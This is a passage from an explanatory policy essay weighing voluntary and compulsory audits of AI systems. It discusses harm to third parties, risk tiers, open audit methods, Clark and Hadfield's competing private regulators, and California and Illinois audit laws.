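The developer would choose the audit without any law if waiting cost it less than $40 million in lost business. Parallel testing makes that more likely by shortening the delay. The argument for mandatory audits is therefore strongest when rivals release models within weeks of each other and audits have to come last. It is weaker for hiring software, whose customers often sign long contracts. A national law would leave domestic developers competing with foreign ones it didn't bind, unless it covered everyone who sells in the country, as the EU's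 AI Act does.

### People who cannot bargain

Even without a rush to release, the market would fail to protect people who have no say in which systems are used on them. A hospital can refuse to buy a sepsis predictor until the developer has had it tested, but a job applicant can't set conditions for a hiring program and often doesn't know it exists. Similarly, the people whose welfare claims Smart Check flagged in Amsterdam could not have applied in another city with a better model.

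The risk to third parties is the hardest argument for the voluntary side to answer, because better information for buyers does not help people who aren't buying. Liability could make the company pay for the harm, but a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence to sue, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. The argument does not by itself justify requiring an independent audit, since lawmakers could start with compulsory self-assessment, as the EU does for most high-risk systems. The case for independent auditors depends on how far lawmakers can trust companies to report their own failures.

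### Can an audit legitimise a system that nobody should build?

Some critics reject the choice between voluntary and compulsory audits. The Center for American Progress (2023) quoted a report's criticism that audits do not address the "power imbalances between Big Tech and the public" and leave most of the work of accountability to those with the fewest resources. The center wanted direct regulation, including a federal privacy law and new competition laws.

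An auditor could have measured the error rates of Amsterdam's welfare model for every group without asking whether a city should score welfare applicants at all. If the model had passed, officials could have cited the result against people like Hans de Zwart, who objected to the whole project. A compulsory audit may give a system even more legitimacy, because the public may mistake a legally required report for official approval. New York's published ratios could have that effect even though the city sets no minimum ratio.

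But testing also gave Amsterdam its reasons to shelve the model, which the city might otherwise have kept using. The sceptics' argument is a good reason to decide first whether a use is acceptable, and to ban some uses whatever their error rates. Since February 2025 the EU has banned a few, including some kinds of social scoring. For uses that remain legal, refusing to audit would leave the same systems in place with less evidence against them.

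### Duties that grow with risk

One compromise is to demand little of low-risk systems and require independent audits of the riskiest. This would reserve scarce auditors for the systems that most need them and spare small companies much of the cost. But it is hard to measure a system's risk before anyone has audited it.

The FRONTIER Act is presented as risk-based, but its duties vary with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance explains. Size is easy to verify, but a small company can build a dangerous model. Thornton and colleagues criticised the EU's draft AI Act for regulating systems only by their use. They wanted it to also take into account a model's abilities and how many people it affects. The final Act partly does this through separate rules for the most capable models.

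Companies will also try to qualify for the lighter duties. New York employers can avoid an audit by giving a score less weight, and US agencies have moved systems out of the high-impact category. To justify tiered duties, a regulator would have to show that the tiers match actual harm. It could check this by auditing a random sample from the lowest tier. If serious faults were nearly as common there as in the top tier, the regulator would need different criteria for assigning tiers.

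### Compulsory audits with open methods

Lawmakers could instead require published audits but let auditors choose the tests. An auditor of a frontier model could then replace an outdated cybersecurity test without waiting for a new law. This answers the objection that a mandate would freeze audit methods, but it gives a lenient auditor more freedom to choose easy tests.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors often checked that platforms had documented their risk assessments but avoided judging whether the risks were under control. Leaving the method open also makes audits harder to compare, whereas New York's fixed formula at least produced comparable ratios.

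Thornton and colleagues suggested having several independent auditors examine the same company and comparing their findings. France already requires two firms to audit the accounts of listed companies jointly and to report any disagreements. A trial in which two qualified teams separately examined the same model could show whether lawmakers can safely leave the choice of methods to auditors. They could do so if the teams usually reached the same verdict. If the verdicts depended mainly on which team the developer hired, the law would need to set at least some common tests.

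### Competing private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more radical division of labour in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar. Their system works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits.
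3. Each AI company must buy regulatory services from one of them.
4. The private regulator writes its own rules, develops tools to check compliance and can collect fines.
5. The government checks whether each private regulator achieves the required outcomes, and withdraws the licence of any that does not.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and less disruptive ways of meeting the government's target. They are not supposed to compete on how safe their clients are, because all of them must meet that target to keep their licences. In an ordinary audit, by contrast, the auditor checks compliance with rules that someone else wrote.

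*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts the idea for frontier models. Its private bodies would control a safe harbour, which a developer would lose if it broke their rules. The government would periodically audit and re-license these bodies.

The whole system depends on the fifth step. A government could check hiring software by rerunning a sample of tests and comparing the impact ratios with its target, but it could learn very little about catastrophic risk from outcomes. If a private regulator oversaw ten frontier models for ten years without a catastrophe, the calculation used earlier for clean test results would rule out only a yearly risk above about 3% per model. A risk just below that would still be far too high. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator by other evidence, such as whether it found faults that officials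 had planted.

If the government's checks on private regulators are weak, AI companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories chose lenient auditors. Strong checks require the government to have much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to provide. Supporters would have to show that a government can catch a bad regulator before its clients cause serious harm, and that there are enough experts to staff several competing regulators.

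California has adopted only a mild version. One early draft of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write safety standards and designate verifiers (California State Assembly), and another could have shielded developers of certified models from liability (LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 instead creates what the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations from 1 January 2027. A companion law, AB 1405, sets independence and transparency standards for auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Under AB 1405, the state has until 1 January 2029 to open its register of auditors.

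### Voluntary now, compulsory from a fixed date

A legislature could also pass an audit requirement now but delay its start by a few years to allow voluntary trials. Auditors could train staff and discard bad methods before anyone faced a penalty. Illinois has done something close to this. It enacted its law in July 2026, and its audits begin in 2028.

The date when audits become mandatory needs to be in the statute from the start, because legislators may never turn a purely voluntary scheme, such as the September 2026 accord, into law.

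Legislatures can change a deadline even after writing it into law. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems six days before the first deadline, and Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before it took effect. Companies that expect a postponement have little reason to prepare, and their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for postponing. A legislature could weaken that argument by specifying a simpler audit that applies if better standards aren't ready in time.

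Supporters of a delayed mandate would have to show that lawmakers will learn something from the trial period. If only confident companies volunteer and they publish only good results, lawmakers will know little more when the mandate takes effect than they did when they passed the law. Volunteers should therefore agree in advance to publish their failures, and the government should report how many companies declined to take part.
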